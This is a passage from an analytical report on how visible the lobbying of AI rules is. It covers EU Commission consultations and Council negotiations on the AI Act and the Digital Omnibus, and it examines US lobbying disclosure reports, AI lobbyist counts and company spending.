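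Meeting counts for recent months tend to be too low because officials can publish meetings late. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study of Omnibus I, a 2026 law that cut companies' sustainability duties, uses data downloaded on 7 October 2026 and leaves out meetings published later. Anyone who repeats the count will probably find more meetings for the same period.

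### Consultations without a public record

Kergueno and colleagues wrote about sustainability, not AI, but the Commission later consulted companies in the same way on its digital laws. On 6 February 2025, the Commission held a closed-door roundtable on the planned Omnibus I instead of a public consultation. It did not publish the agenda, participants or minutes, relying on the exemption for information that it requests. Transparency International got the list of participants only 17 months later, by appealing under EU rules after an unsuccessful document request.

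Of the 110 organisations on the list, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 called themselves NGOs. Twelve were not in the Transparency Register, so a head of unit could not have met them in an ordinary lobbying meeting. The Commission identified one participant only as a "grocery retail company". The participants made up about 0.5 percent of registered organisations but accounted for more than a tenth of all Commission meetings published since December 2024. This supports the claim that the Commission invited organisations it already knew, but it doesn't show that the Commission chose them because they agreed with it, since organisations with much at stake in a law tend both to seek meetings and to receive invitations.

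Transparency International concludes that such consultations create a severe risk of policy capture. The Commission rejects the criticism (Verstl, 2026, *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*). It had earlier described the roundtable as part of its "intense outreach to stakeholders". In November 2025, the European Ombudsman agreed with the critics on procedure, finding maladministration and criticising the opaque choice of participants and the small number of NGOs. The Commission has since begun to revise its consultation rules. Kergueno and colleagues warn that the revision sets no transparency, balance or registration requirements for such events, which would make the exception normal practice.

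The Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus partly through "reality checks", closed workshops in which officials ask invited participants how existing rules work in practice. Its digital department held five of them in September 2025. They fall outside the Commission's standard transparency rules, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda*. On 16 October, Vranken filed a document request for the names of the organisations that were invited or attended. The Commission had to answer by 6 November, but on that day it extended the deadline to 27 November because it had to consult other departments. The new deadline fell after 19 November, when it planned to publish the proposal. Vranken objected that EU law allows extensions only in exceptional cases and that the request was for a simple list, and the Commission then sent a reply.

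Of the 138 people who attended the workshops, 114 came from companies and 9 from civil society. The workshops were more one-sided than the Commission's published meetings and its other consultations, though the comparison is rough because each source counts something different.

| Setting | Business | NGOs or civil society | What the source counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Register, April 2026 | 47% | 27% | Organisations |
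| Published Commission meetings, December 2024 to April 2025 | 67% | 16% | Organisations at meetings |
| Cabinet meetings, 2025 | 69% | 16% | Meetings |
| Implementation dialogues | 71% | 11% | Participants |
| Roundtable on Omnibus I, February 2025 | At least two-thirds | 12% | Organisations |
| Digital Omnibus workshops, September 2025 | 83% | 7% | Attendees |

The second row gives Transparency International's figures, as reported by Trindade Pereira in *Who has the Commission had meetings with*. Each commissioner must hold implementation dialogues, shown in the fourth row, at least twice a year to hear about problems with existing rules.

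The Commission can reasonably defend holding workshops full of companies. The people who must apply a rule know best where it is unclear or needlessly expensive, and a workshop about such problems will attract more companies than charities. The Commission also ran three public consultations, one of them on AI, along with a general call for evidence and a panel of small businesses, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. Transparency International's main complaint about Omnibus I, that a private roundtable replaced a public consultation, therefore does not apply to the Digital Omnibus.

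The imbalance still matters because rules that burden companies often protect other people. A developer may find it costly to keep records on a system that screens job applicants, but a rejected applicant may need those records to prove discrimination. With 9 civil society attendees spread over five workshops, officials may have heard many times about the cost to developers and hardly at all about the protection for applicants. Minutes would show whether that happened, and under the ordinary rules the Commission would have had to publish them within two weeks, well before it presented the proposal.

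### Who helped to draft the Code of Practice and the AI standards

The meeting records also show little about two other texts that determine what the AI Act demands in practice. The Commission had 13 independent experts draft one of them, the Code of Practice, between September 2024 and July 2025. More than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts and join working groups. Makers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this as privileged access.

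The workshops had a practical justification. Only model makers would have to follow the Code, and they could refuse to sign it, so a text they all rejected would have achieved little. The Commission published the experts' names and successive drafts, so outsiders could see what changed between versions, including when a safeguard became weaker. They could not see who had argued for a change, because each company's requests in the workshops remained private.

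Even less is public about the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows the official European standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, whose members join mainly through national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations, but these associations cannot vote.

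Industry experts have always written much of Europe's technical standards, because they know the products. Their role is easier to defend when a standard covers the strength of a cable than when it covers how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. The members of the committee drafting the AI standards are not EU officials, so the publication rules of the Commission and the Parliament do not apply to them. They draft in private, and outsiders normally see a standard only when the national standards bodies invite public comments. Monitors can look up a company's meeting with a head of unit about AI standards, but they will find no comparable record of what that company's employees propose inside the committee.

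## Why is lobbying of governments in the Council so hard to see?

The Council has as much say over the AI Act as the Parliament does, but no EU rule requires most of its negotiators to publish whom they meet. They are ministers, diplomats and officials of 27 national governments, so the transparency rules that the EU institutions set for themselves do not bind them. Whether the public can find out about these meetings depends on national law and on each government's willingness to disclose them.

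### How a law moves through the Council

Governments work through a Commission proposal in three stages:

1. In a working party, officials and diplomats from every member state go through the text article by article. The presidency, the government whose six-month turn it is, chairs the meetings and drafts compromise texts.
2. The member states' ambassadors to the EU, called permanent representatives, settle most of the remaining disputes in a committee known as Coreper. Their deputies handle some subjects in Coreper I, and the ambassadors handle the others in Coreper II.
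3. Ministers adopt the Council's position, usually without debate if the ambassadors have already agreed.

The presidency then negotiates a final text with the Parliament and brings it back for approval.

Lobbyists can approach governments at several points. Ministries in the national capitals decide what a government wants and send instructions to Brussels. Diplomats in the permanent representations, the member states' offices there, carry out those instructions and advise their capitals on what other governments will accept. The presidency is an especially attractive target because it chooses whose wording goes into the compromise text. AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Europe, tries to meet every presidency, according to its *Engaging with Denmark before the upcoming Danish Presidency* (2025).

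A company does not need to win over all 27 governments. Most laws, including those on AI, pass if 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population support them. Four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the population, so they need only one ally to do so. Good contacts in the governments of two or three large countries can therefore be more useful to a company than dozens of meetings with the Commission.

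### What the rules cover

The Council adopted its own lobbying rules on 6 May 2021, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts new rules making registration of interest representatives mandatory*. The rules are narrower than that title suggests, because the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the regulation of contacts* (2021) applies only to the General Secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the Council's work but have no vote. The secretary-general and directors-general may hold arranged meetings only with lobbyists in the EU Transparency Register. Lobbyists must also register before they attend the secretariat's briefings or speak at its public events.

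The European Court of Auditors found that the Council's secretariat only encourages its less senior staff to check the lobbying register before a meeting. It also found that nobody in the secretariat, however senior, had to publish meetings with lobbyists. Secretariat staff do not decide the positions of member states such as France or Poland.

The governments themselves made only a political promise. Under a draft joint statement that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated in April 2021, member states would "voluntarily apply" the registration requirement, in accordance with national law, to meetings of their ambassador and deputy ambassador during their presidency and the six months before it. The statement does not mention publishing these meetings, although the auditors understood the governments to have promised that too.

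The promise covers only four diplomats at a time, from the governments holding the current and next presidencies. Each government holds the presidency once every thirteen and a half years, so its ambassador is covered for 12 months out of every 162. The promise never covers the diplomats who negotiate in the working parties, known as attachés, or ministers and their officials at home.

A lobbyist who speaks at a Council working party is easier to trace than one who has lunch with an attaché. Outsiders need the Council's authorisation to attend, and the request goes to the ambassadors as a written note. The Council of the EU's *Coreper II, 15 April 2026* (2026) includes seven such notes among the papers for a single meeting of ambassadors. One of them concerns an EU agency, so not all of the guests are lobbyists.

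### What the presidencies published

Some governments had begun to publish their lobby meetings before 2021. *A glimmer of light in the EU Council's black box?* (Teixeira 2020), written for Transparency International's Brussels office, traces the practice. The Dutch representation was the first to publish, for its 2016 presidency, but other governments did not follow at once. Romania, Finland and Croatia, which held the presidency from January 2019 to June 2020, were the first three consecutive presidencies to do so. Finland also disclosed its ministers' meetings with interest groups.

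Poland and Denmark held the presidency in 2025, and Cyprus and Ireland in 2026. Lithuania takes over in January 2027, so the promise has applied to it since July 2026.

Denmark's record is the fullest of these. In 2025 its ambassador and deputy met only registered lobbyists, according to *Transparency*, a web page of Denmark's Permanent Representation to the EU. The page's monthly lists of the ambassador's meetings start in February 2021, four years before the promise applied to Denmark, and continue after its presidency ended. The deputy's meetings are on a separate page, and anyone who wants the whole record has to open 126 monthly files.

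The files are often vague about the subject of a meeting, though they name the people who came, which the Commission's minutes do not. The Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU (2025) recorded that the deputy met the head of AmCham EU in February 2025 to discuss the "Danish Presidency of the Council". The subject of a June meeting with the US Chamber of Commerce was "DK Presidency".

The Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU (2025) listed the same subject for a meeting a day earlier with the Confederation of Danish Industry. A presidency deals with every law before the Council, so such an entry could cover AI, pesticides or something else.

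Poland's page has much less information. *Transparency*, from the Permanent Representation of Poland to the EU, is meant to give an overview of the meetings that the ambassador and deputies hold with companies and other organisations. It has only one PDF, for July 2026, a year after the Polish presidency ended. To find out which companies the ambassador met while chairing Coreper in early 2025, people have to look elsewhere or file a document request.

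Lithuania's list has the opposite weakness to Denmark's. The *Transparency register* of Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU puts all its entries on one page and gives each organisation's number in the EU register, so a monitor can match entries without guessing at names. But it leaves out the subject of each meeting, so nobody can tell from the list whether the deputy ambassador's meetings with Microsoft on 13 October 2026 and Google three days later covered AI.

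The Netherlands, which last held the presidency in 2016, goes further than any of them. *Transparency lists 2025* (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the EU, 2025) covers the whole office, including the attachés' departments. It includes meetings held in the representation's building or by video, so a meeting at a company's own office may not appear.

| Government | Whose meetings | Subject given? | EU register number? |
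|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Ambassador and deputy | Yes, often vague | No |
| Lithuania | Ambassador, deputy and one other senior diplomat | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Whole representation | Yes | Not among the details promised |

Web searches do not readily turn up comparable lists from the Cypriot and Irish presidencies, though such lists may exist. The Cypriot lists would be particularly important because Cyprus chaired the Council's negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

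The Danish case also shows how much lobbying the promise leaves out. The day after AmCham EU's head met the Danish deputy in Brussels, its delegation began a three-day visit to Copenhagen, where it met four ministers, including the one for digital affairs. The promise covers the Brussels meeting but not the ones in Copenhagen, which AmCham EU announced itself.

### What national registers add

National registers could fill part of the gap by recording companies' lobbying of national ministries about EU laws. By September 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors, eight member states had mandatory registers, four had voluntary ones and fifteen had none.

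Germany's mandatory lobbying register has covered the federal government and the Bundestag, the national parliament, since January 2022. It also covers lobbying of members' staff, who are assumed to pass messages on. Since a reform in 2024, lobbyists have had to name the specific measures they want to influence and upload their main position papers. Monitors can therefore sometimes read what a company asked for, which the EU register does not show. They still cannot see when the company met a minister, or whether the minister took up the request in Brussels.

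French lobbyists report once a year to an independent authority, so a report on lobbying over an EU law may appear after the Council has voted. Lobbyists state the subject and the type of official they approached, such as a minister or a minister's adviser, but not the official's name or the date of the contact.

Ireland's register is the most useful of the three for tracking lobbying on EU laws. Lobbyists file returns every four months and name the officials they contacted, the subject and the result they wanted. The law's criminal penalties are a fine of up to €2,500 or up to two years in prison. The law also covers officials in Brussels. In 2018, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the meetings of "Designated Public Officials", the people whom lobbyists must report contacting, at the Irish representation. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2018) released diary records for the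 ambassador and the deputy.

Each register covers only its own government. Anyone trying to find out who lobbied the 27 governments on the AI Act would have to search a dozen registers with different rules and would find nothing for the remaining countries.

### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

Journalists revealed the Council's biggest fight over the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, during the final negotiations with the Parliament. Reporters obtained a joint paper in which the three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead.

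Two young European developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had a lot at stake and lobbied against strict rules for AI models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it.

The official records would have revealed little of this at the time. The governments' promise covered only the current and next presidencies, Spain and Belgium, so it did not apply to diplomats from Germany, France or Italy. Germany did not yet require lobbyists to name specific measures, France's yearly reports came later, and Italy had only a voluntary register.

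Governments also had their own reasons to resist the rules. They wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and they might have worried about the cost of regulation without any prompting from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The episode is therefore good evidence that companies and governments shared a position, but weaker evidence that the companies created it. Records of meetings in Paris and Berlin before November would help show who took the position first. The final AI Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

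### Who lobbied on the Digital Omnibus on AI?

Outsiders can follow the governments' positions on the 2026 law fairly closely. Cyprus put the proposal to a working party of diplomats on 9 January, according to the agenda in the Council of the EU's *Meeting of the Antici Group (Simplification)* (2025). In February, Cyprus asked for written comments on its second compromise text, and 21 governments replied. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects the replies under each government's name. Denmark and Ireland wanted fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules. Finland opposed adding new bans because they might slow the law down.

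National parliaments are another source of information about governments' positions. In a March 2026 letter to parliament, *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2026), a Dutch minister said the government wanted a shorter delay for stand-alone high-risk systems but could not find enough support. The letter also included two joint papers on a separate proposal about data and other digital rules, one of them signed by France, Germany, Italy and three other governments. Reporters had to obtain a paper of that kind in 2023, but this time a government published one.

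Monitors can set these positions beside what companies asked for in public. The contacts between the two are much harder to reconstruct.

| Possible contact | What outsiders can find | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and the Danish ambassador, late 2025 | Monthly lists with names | Often, whether AI came up |
| Companies and the Dutch representation | Lists with dates and topics | What anyone said |
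| Companies and other governments' attachés | Usually nothing, unless a document request succeeds | Who met whom, and when |
| Companies and national ministries | Entries in some national registers | In most countries, any record at all |

The published subject of a meeting can be too vague to show whether AI was discussed. On 3 November 2025, sixteen days before the Commission proposed the law, the Danish ambassador received thirteen people from AmCham EU, including a senior vice-president of IBM, which sells AI systems to businesses. The Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU (2025) listed the subject as "About Danish Presidency". The delegation also included managers from ExxonMobil and UPS, so AI may have taken up most of the meeting or none of it.

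The deputy's later files are more specific but do not settle the matter either. In March 2026 the deputy discussed "the Omnibus agenda" with Danish employers (Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU, 2026). The AI law was the seventh omnibus, so the phrase could refer to any of several laws. In April the deputy met a cloud industry group about the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is a different law (Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU, 2026).

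The promise also leaves out most of the diplomats in this law's working party, who were mostly the ambassadors' close assistants, known as Anticis. *Permanent Representation staff*, from the Permanent Representation of Ireland to the EU, lists Anticis separately from the ambassador and deputy. A company could have lobbied all 27 diplomats in the working party without the promise requiring a single entry.

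The timing also makes the search harder. Germany's comments refer to a position paper it submitted on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission published its proposal. Any companies that helped shape that paper did so before Cyprus took over the Council presidency, and perhaps before most monitors were following the file.

Document requests can recover some of these contacts, but the results vary. In *Lobbying on Global Gateway since 1 January 2025*, Verheecke asked the Danish representation about its officials' meetings with businesses on the EU's overseas investment programme, and the request succeeded. When Verheecke asked Cyprus about its pesticides attaché's meetings with outsiders, the first reply gave only the attaché's contact details. In an earlier case, Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs said the closest thing it had to a list of meetings was a work diary. Where officials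 keep no list, a requester may have to sort through a year of appointments.

### Why governments keep it confidential

One of the two main reasons governments give for leaving their permanent representations out of EU transparency rules is legal. They say these offices belong to the member states and are not part of the Council, so the rules cannot bind them. A Council legal opinion reached the same conclusion, according to *TI EU welcomes lobby transparency deal that includes Council* (Teixeira, 2020). Teixeira replies that governments make EU law through these offices, and that leaving the matter to national law achieves little in countries without lobbying rules.

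The legal argument limits what the EU can impose, but governments can still publish their meetings on their own. The Dutch already do so for their whole representation, and the Danes continued after their presidency ended.

The other reason is that negotiators need to trust one another. In February 2026 the Council's secretariat refused to release part of an Italian statement on a law against child sexual abuse, after Italy objected that full disclosure could harm relations between member states and the trust that negotiations require. The secretariat also said it held no minutes of the relevant working party meeting and had no general duty to write any. The Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2026) reproduces the refusal and the applicant's reply.

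The applicant doubted that the presidency had no written record of which governments supported the text, since the presidency had to judge whether the text had a majority. The applicant also cited a 2013 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ruling against the Council's refusal to name the governments behind proposed amendments.

Negotiators have a case for some privacy, since ministers may find it easier to give ground if they can test compromises without every concession making the news at home. But this only justifies keeping discussions between governments private. A list showing that an attaché met Google about the AI Act would reveal nothing about Italy's or Denmark's fallback position, so trust between governments is a poor reason to withhold it.

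## What do US lobbying reports show about AI, and what do they leave out?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires American lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter what they earned or spent and which subjects they worked on. The EU Transparency Register, by contrast, is based only on an agreement between institutions. Breaking the American law can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation or, after a criminal conviction, up to five years in prison. The American reports give newer and more precise spending figures than the EU register, but they contain much less information about contacts with officials than the meeting records the European Commission publishes.

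### Who must register

Two officers of Congress collect the reports and explain the rules in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The client or an employer pays them.
2. They contact covered officials more than once on the client's behalf.
3. Lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client over any three-month period. Research and preparation for contacts count towards the 20 percent.

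Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, the president's executive office, senior political appointees, generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so an AI company's engineer could speak every week with the career official who drafts an agency's testing standards, and those conversations would not count as lobbying contacts.

Small amounts of lobbying are exempt from registration. In 2026 a lobbying firm must register for a client only if it earns more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The U.S. Code still gives the original amounts, $2,500 and $10,000, but the law adjusts them for inflation every four years. The current thresholds took effect in January 2025, up from $3,000 and $14,000, according to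 Inside Political Law (2025), a legal blog.

These sums are tiny beside the budgets of the big AI companies, so the 20 percent test matters more. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist under the law, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

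### What a quarterly report contains

Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends, so journalists could write about companies' spending from July to September 2026 on 21 October, months sooner than the EU register's yearly updates would allow. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, and a company with its own lobbyists files one report for itself.

| Subject | What the report gives | What it leaves out |
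|---|---|---|
| Money | Total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | How much went to each issue |
| Topic | A general issue code, a description in the filer's own words, and bill numbers | Whether the client supported or opposed a bill |
| Officials | The chamber of Congress or the agency | The official's name and the date of the contact |
| Lobbyists | Their names, and senior government jobs they held in the previous 20 years | Staff who do not meet the definition of a lobbyist |

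Filers choose the issue code from a fixed list of broad subjects such as "Taxes", "Trade" and "Defense". The list has no code for AI. Companies that lobby on AI pick another code and mention AI in the free-text description, so anyone who wants to count AI lobbying has to search that text. Under the guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, because a reader should be able to tell from the report what the client was interested in. Filers do not have to disclose what the client wanted, however, so a report could state that a company lobbied on a bill to override state AI laws without revealing whether the company supported it.

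Anthropic reported that it spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and that its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline and led to urgent negotiations. The law does not require the company to report whether its lobbyists went to the department before or after the controls, whom they met, or what they offered.

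### How many lobbyists work on AI?

The most detailed count comes from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "large language model". Of the lobbyists they found for 2025, 90 percent had named AI itself. To calculate AI's share of all lobbying, they used the total number of federal lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics.

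| Year | AI lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist–client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The last column counts a lobbyist once for every client, so a person who lobbies on AI for five companies adds five. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer this measure because it captures extra work that a count of people would miss. It is also easy to mistake for a count of people. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), published by the news site Sludge, reported that the number of lobbyists had risen to 6,110, although it also correctly gave the number of people as 3,570.

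Clients such as companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the accounting software maker Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Most of the corporate lobbying came from clients outside the software industry, including 57 in defence. In Washington, as in Brussels, AI lobbying involves many more organisations than the companies that build the models.

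Keyword searches miss some AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a company that writes "energy infrastructure" when it means data centres. They excluded such entries because the phrase also covers many other subjects. A search could also miss a report that mentioned only export controls on advanced chips, although those controls affect which companies and countries can train large models.

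The same method overstates how much attention AI gets. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The 26 percent is therefore the share of lobbyists who reported any work on AI, not the share of their time spent on it.

Part of the growth may also come from lobbyists who added AI to their existing work. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, but the number of all federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Unless many lobbyists left the profession and AI specialists replaced them, a large share of the new AI lobbyists must already have been lobbyists. Some took on new AI work, and others may have begun to describe old work on health software or drones as AI. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now" (*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*).

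The rise is still too large and too steady to come only from a change of wording. The number of clients did not grow from 2020 to 2022, then more than tripled in three years. The increase began in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Tanglis and O'Grady's data cannot establish their further claim that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", because the reports do not record clients' positions and corporate clients disagree with one another. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, a corporate trade group for record labels, wants stronger protection against AI companies that train on copyrighted music. Some AI developers also favour more oversight. Congress has passed no broad AI law, but the Senate has also rejected the limit on state AI laws that leading AI companies wanted, and heavy lobbying is consistent with both results.

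### How much money goes into AI lobbying?

Money is harder to measure than lobbyists because a report gives one total for all its issues. Take an invented company that files a report for $4 million and lists ten issues, one of them AI. Its AI lobbying depends entirely on the method:

| Method | AI lobbying |
|---|---|
| Count the whole report | $4 million |
| Divide the total equally among the issues | $0.4 million |
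| Count only what the report states | Unknown |

The first figure is an upper limit. The second looks more careful but has no better basis, since the company may have spent $3 million on AI or almost nothing. Counting whole reports can also show growth that never happened. If the company lobbied on nine issues last year and added AI this year without spending more, its AI lobbying would appear to jump from zero to $4 million.

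Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, calculated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from clients whose reports mentioned AI. They earned $37.2 million of this in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The total includes the full amount from each report, and Bloomberg Government warns that some of the money paid for work on other issues. Its keywords are also broader than Public Citizen's and include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses".

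The $130 million figure is too low in another respect, because it leaves out companies' own reports. It includes what Microsoft or Meta paid outside firms but not the salaries and offices of their own lobbyists. The reports don't show whether the spending on other issues that Bloomberg Government counts is larger than the in-house spending it omits. The figure is more useful for comparing years because the method stays the same, though a growing habit of mentioning AI would raise the totals for recent years.

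Its breakdown by client shows that critics of AI companies also spend heavily on lobbying. The record labels' association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and major AI investor. Andreessen Horowitz's payments had more than tripled in a year. A songwriters' and publishers' group paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did.

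### What the company totals show

Companies' own reports avoid part of this problem because they cover in-house staff as well as payments to outside firms. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives first-half 2026 totals for all the companies below except Meta. Meta's figure is the sum of the first-quarter amount reported by Fortune (2026) and the second-quarter amount reported by Axios.

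| Company | Second quarter of 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | about $13.1 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |

Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, when it spent $3.1 million, and OpenAI's spending nearly doubled compared with the first half of 2025. Because these companies specialize in AI, their whole lobbying budgets are a fair estimate of their AI lobbying, as in the EU register. Meta's total is a poor estimate because its lobbyists also worked on privacy and children's online safety. Its spending barely changed, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026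 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Meta may have moved money from other subjects to AI during that year, but the totals don't show whether it did.

Even these totals are not strictly comparable, because the law lets companies calculate their spending using the tax code's definitions of lobbying instead of the LDA's. The tax definition includes lobbying state governments and urging the public to contact their representatives, and companies that use it may not subtract those costs. If two AI companies both campaigned against a California AI bill, and only one used the tax definition, the campaign would raise that company's federal total but not the other's.

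Adding up the amounts in these reports counts some dollars twice, as it would in the EU register. A company's total includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income. It also includes the share of its trade association dues spent on lobbying, which the association reports again.

Double counting of outside firms' fees may explain why published totals disagree. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reviewed the new filings in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, OpenAI and Anthropic reported $3.17 million between them in that quarter, and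 Anthropic outspent Nvidia, so the three together can't have reported more than about $5.2 million. The Albanian news site 24 Orë put the third-quarter total at almost $6 million in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026). All of these figures point to a record quarter, so the trend is safer to quote than the amount.

News reports can also mislabel lobbying totals. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), from the political reform group Issue One, found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune attributed the same $20 million to the 11 companies alone.

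### How accurate are the reports?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a sample of reports every year. Its newest audit, GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), came out on 30 June 2026. The auditors drew 101 quarterly reports at random from more than 71,000, interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to back up what they had filed. They found that:

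- lobbyists could document their income or spending for an estimated 94 percent of reports
- they could document every agency they had listed in 81 percent of the reports that listed any
- they could document all the listed lobbyists in 80 percent of reports
- about 22 percent of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points.

The law does not require lobbyists to keep documents, so a missing document does not prove that a report is wrong. The spending figures therefore look fairly sound, and sounder than those in the EU register. The reports are weakest on the revolving door, and a monitor who relies on them to find former officials among AI companies' lobbyists will probably miss some.

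The auditors checked the general issue codes but did not ask lobbyists to confirm the free-text description, which the AI counts depend on. A lobbyist who left AI out of the description, or added it to impress clients, could therefore have passed the audit. The sample also covers every industry, so it cannot show whether AI companies report more or less accurately than others.

Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. When a lobbyist misses a report and ignores a written notice for 60 days, the Secretary or the Clerk refers the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of them. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm. The office's files mostly concern missing reports rather than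 false ones. It took no civil or criminal action under the LDA in 2025, so the law's heavy penalties serve mainly as a threat. The office told the auditors that it has enough authority and resources, and that lobbyists have responded faster since it began sending automatic emails that year.

### Influence without registration

The GAO does not look for people who should have registered but did not. Congress asked it to audit only the reports that lobbyists file, and the law does not require it to check whether those reports cover all of a lobbyist's activity. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) criticised an earlier audit for the same omission. Compliance among registered lobbyists can therefore be high even if a large amount of lobbying goes unreported.

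A chief executive can legally fly to Washington to meet a senior official without being listed as a lobbyist, unless lobbying fills at least a fifth of their working time. If the company is already registered, it must include the cost of the trip in its reported spending, but it does not have to name the executive. The count of 3,570 AI lobbyists therefore leaves out some of the people officials are most likely to listen to.

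Lobbying reports can leave out paid advice. TurbineOne, which makes AI for the military, hired the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to help with its message on AI. Forbes Tate was among the 20 firms that earned most from AI lobbying in 2025, but it was not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees from that work did not appear in any report it filed. Bloomberg Government, which described the arrangement, did not suggest that it broke the law. The law does not treat consultants as lobbyists if they advise a company on whom to approach and what to say but do not contact officials themselves. A registered company that buys such advice to prepare its own lobbying must include the cost in the total it reports, but general advice on messaging falls outside the rules.

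The law also excludes advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives, unless a company reports under the tax definition of lobbying. The law does not count election spending. AI developers and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

The LDA hardly covers some decisions that matter to AI companies. Data centres need large amounts of electricity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the rules for connecting them to the grid. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how data centre companies have turned to the consultations in which grid operators and market participants work out these rules. A consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former chairman of the commission, represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic,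 in the consultations of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The coalition also hired registered lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025, and that work appears in the quarterly reports, but its work inside PJM does not.

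## How visible are election money, White House access and state lobbying in the US?

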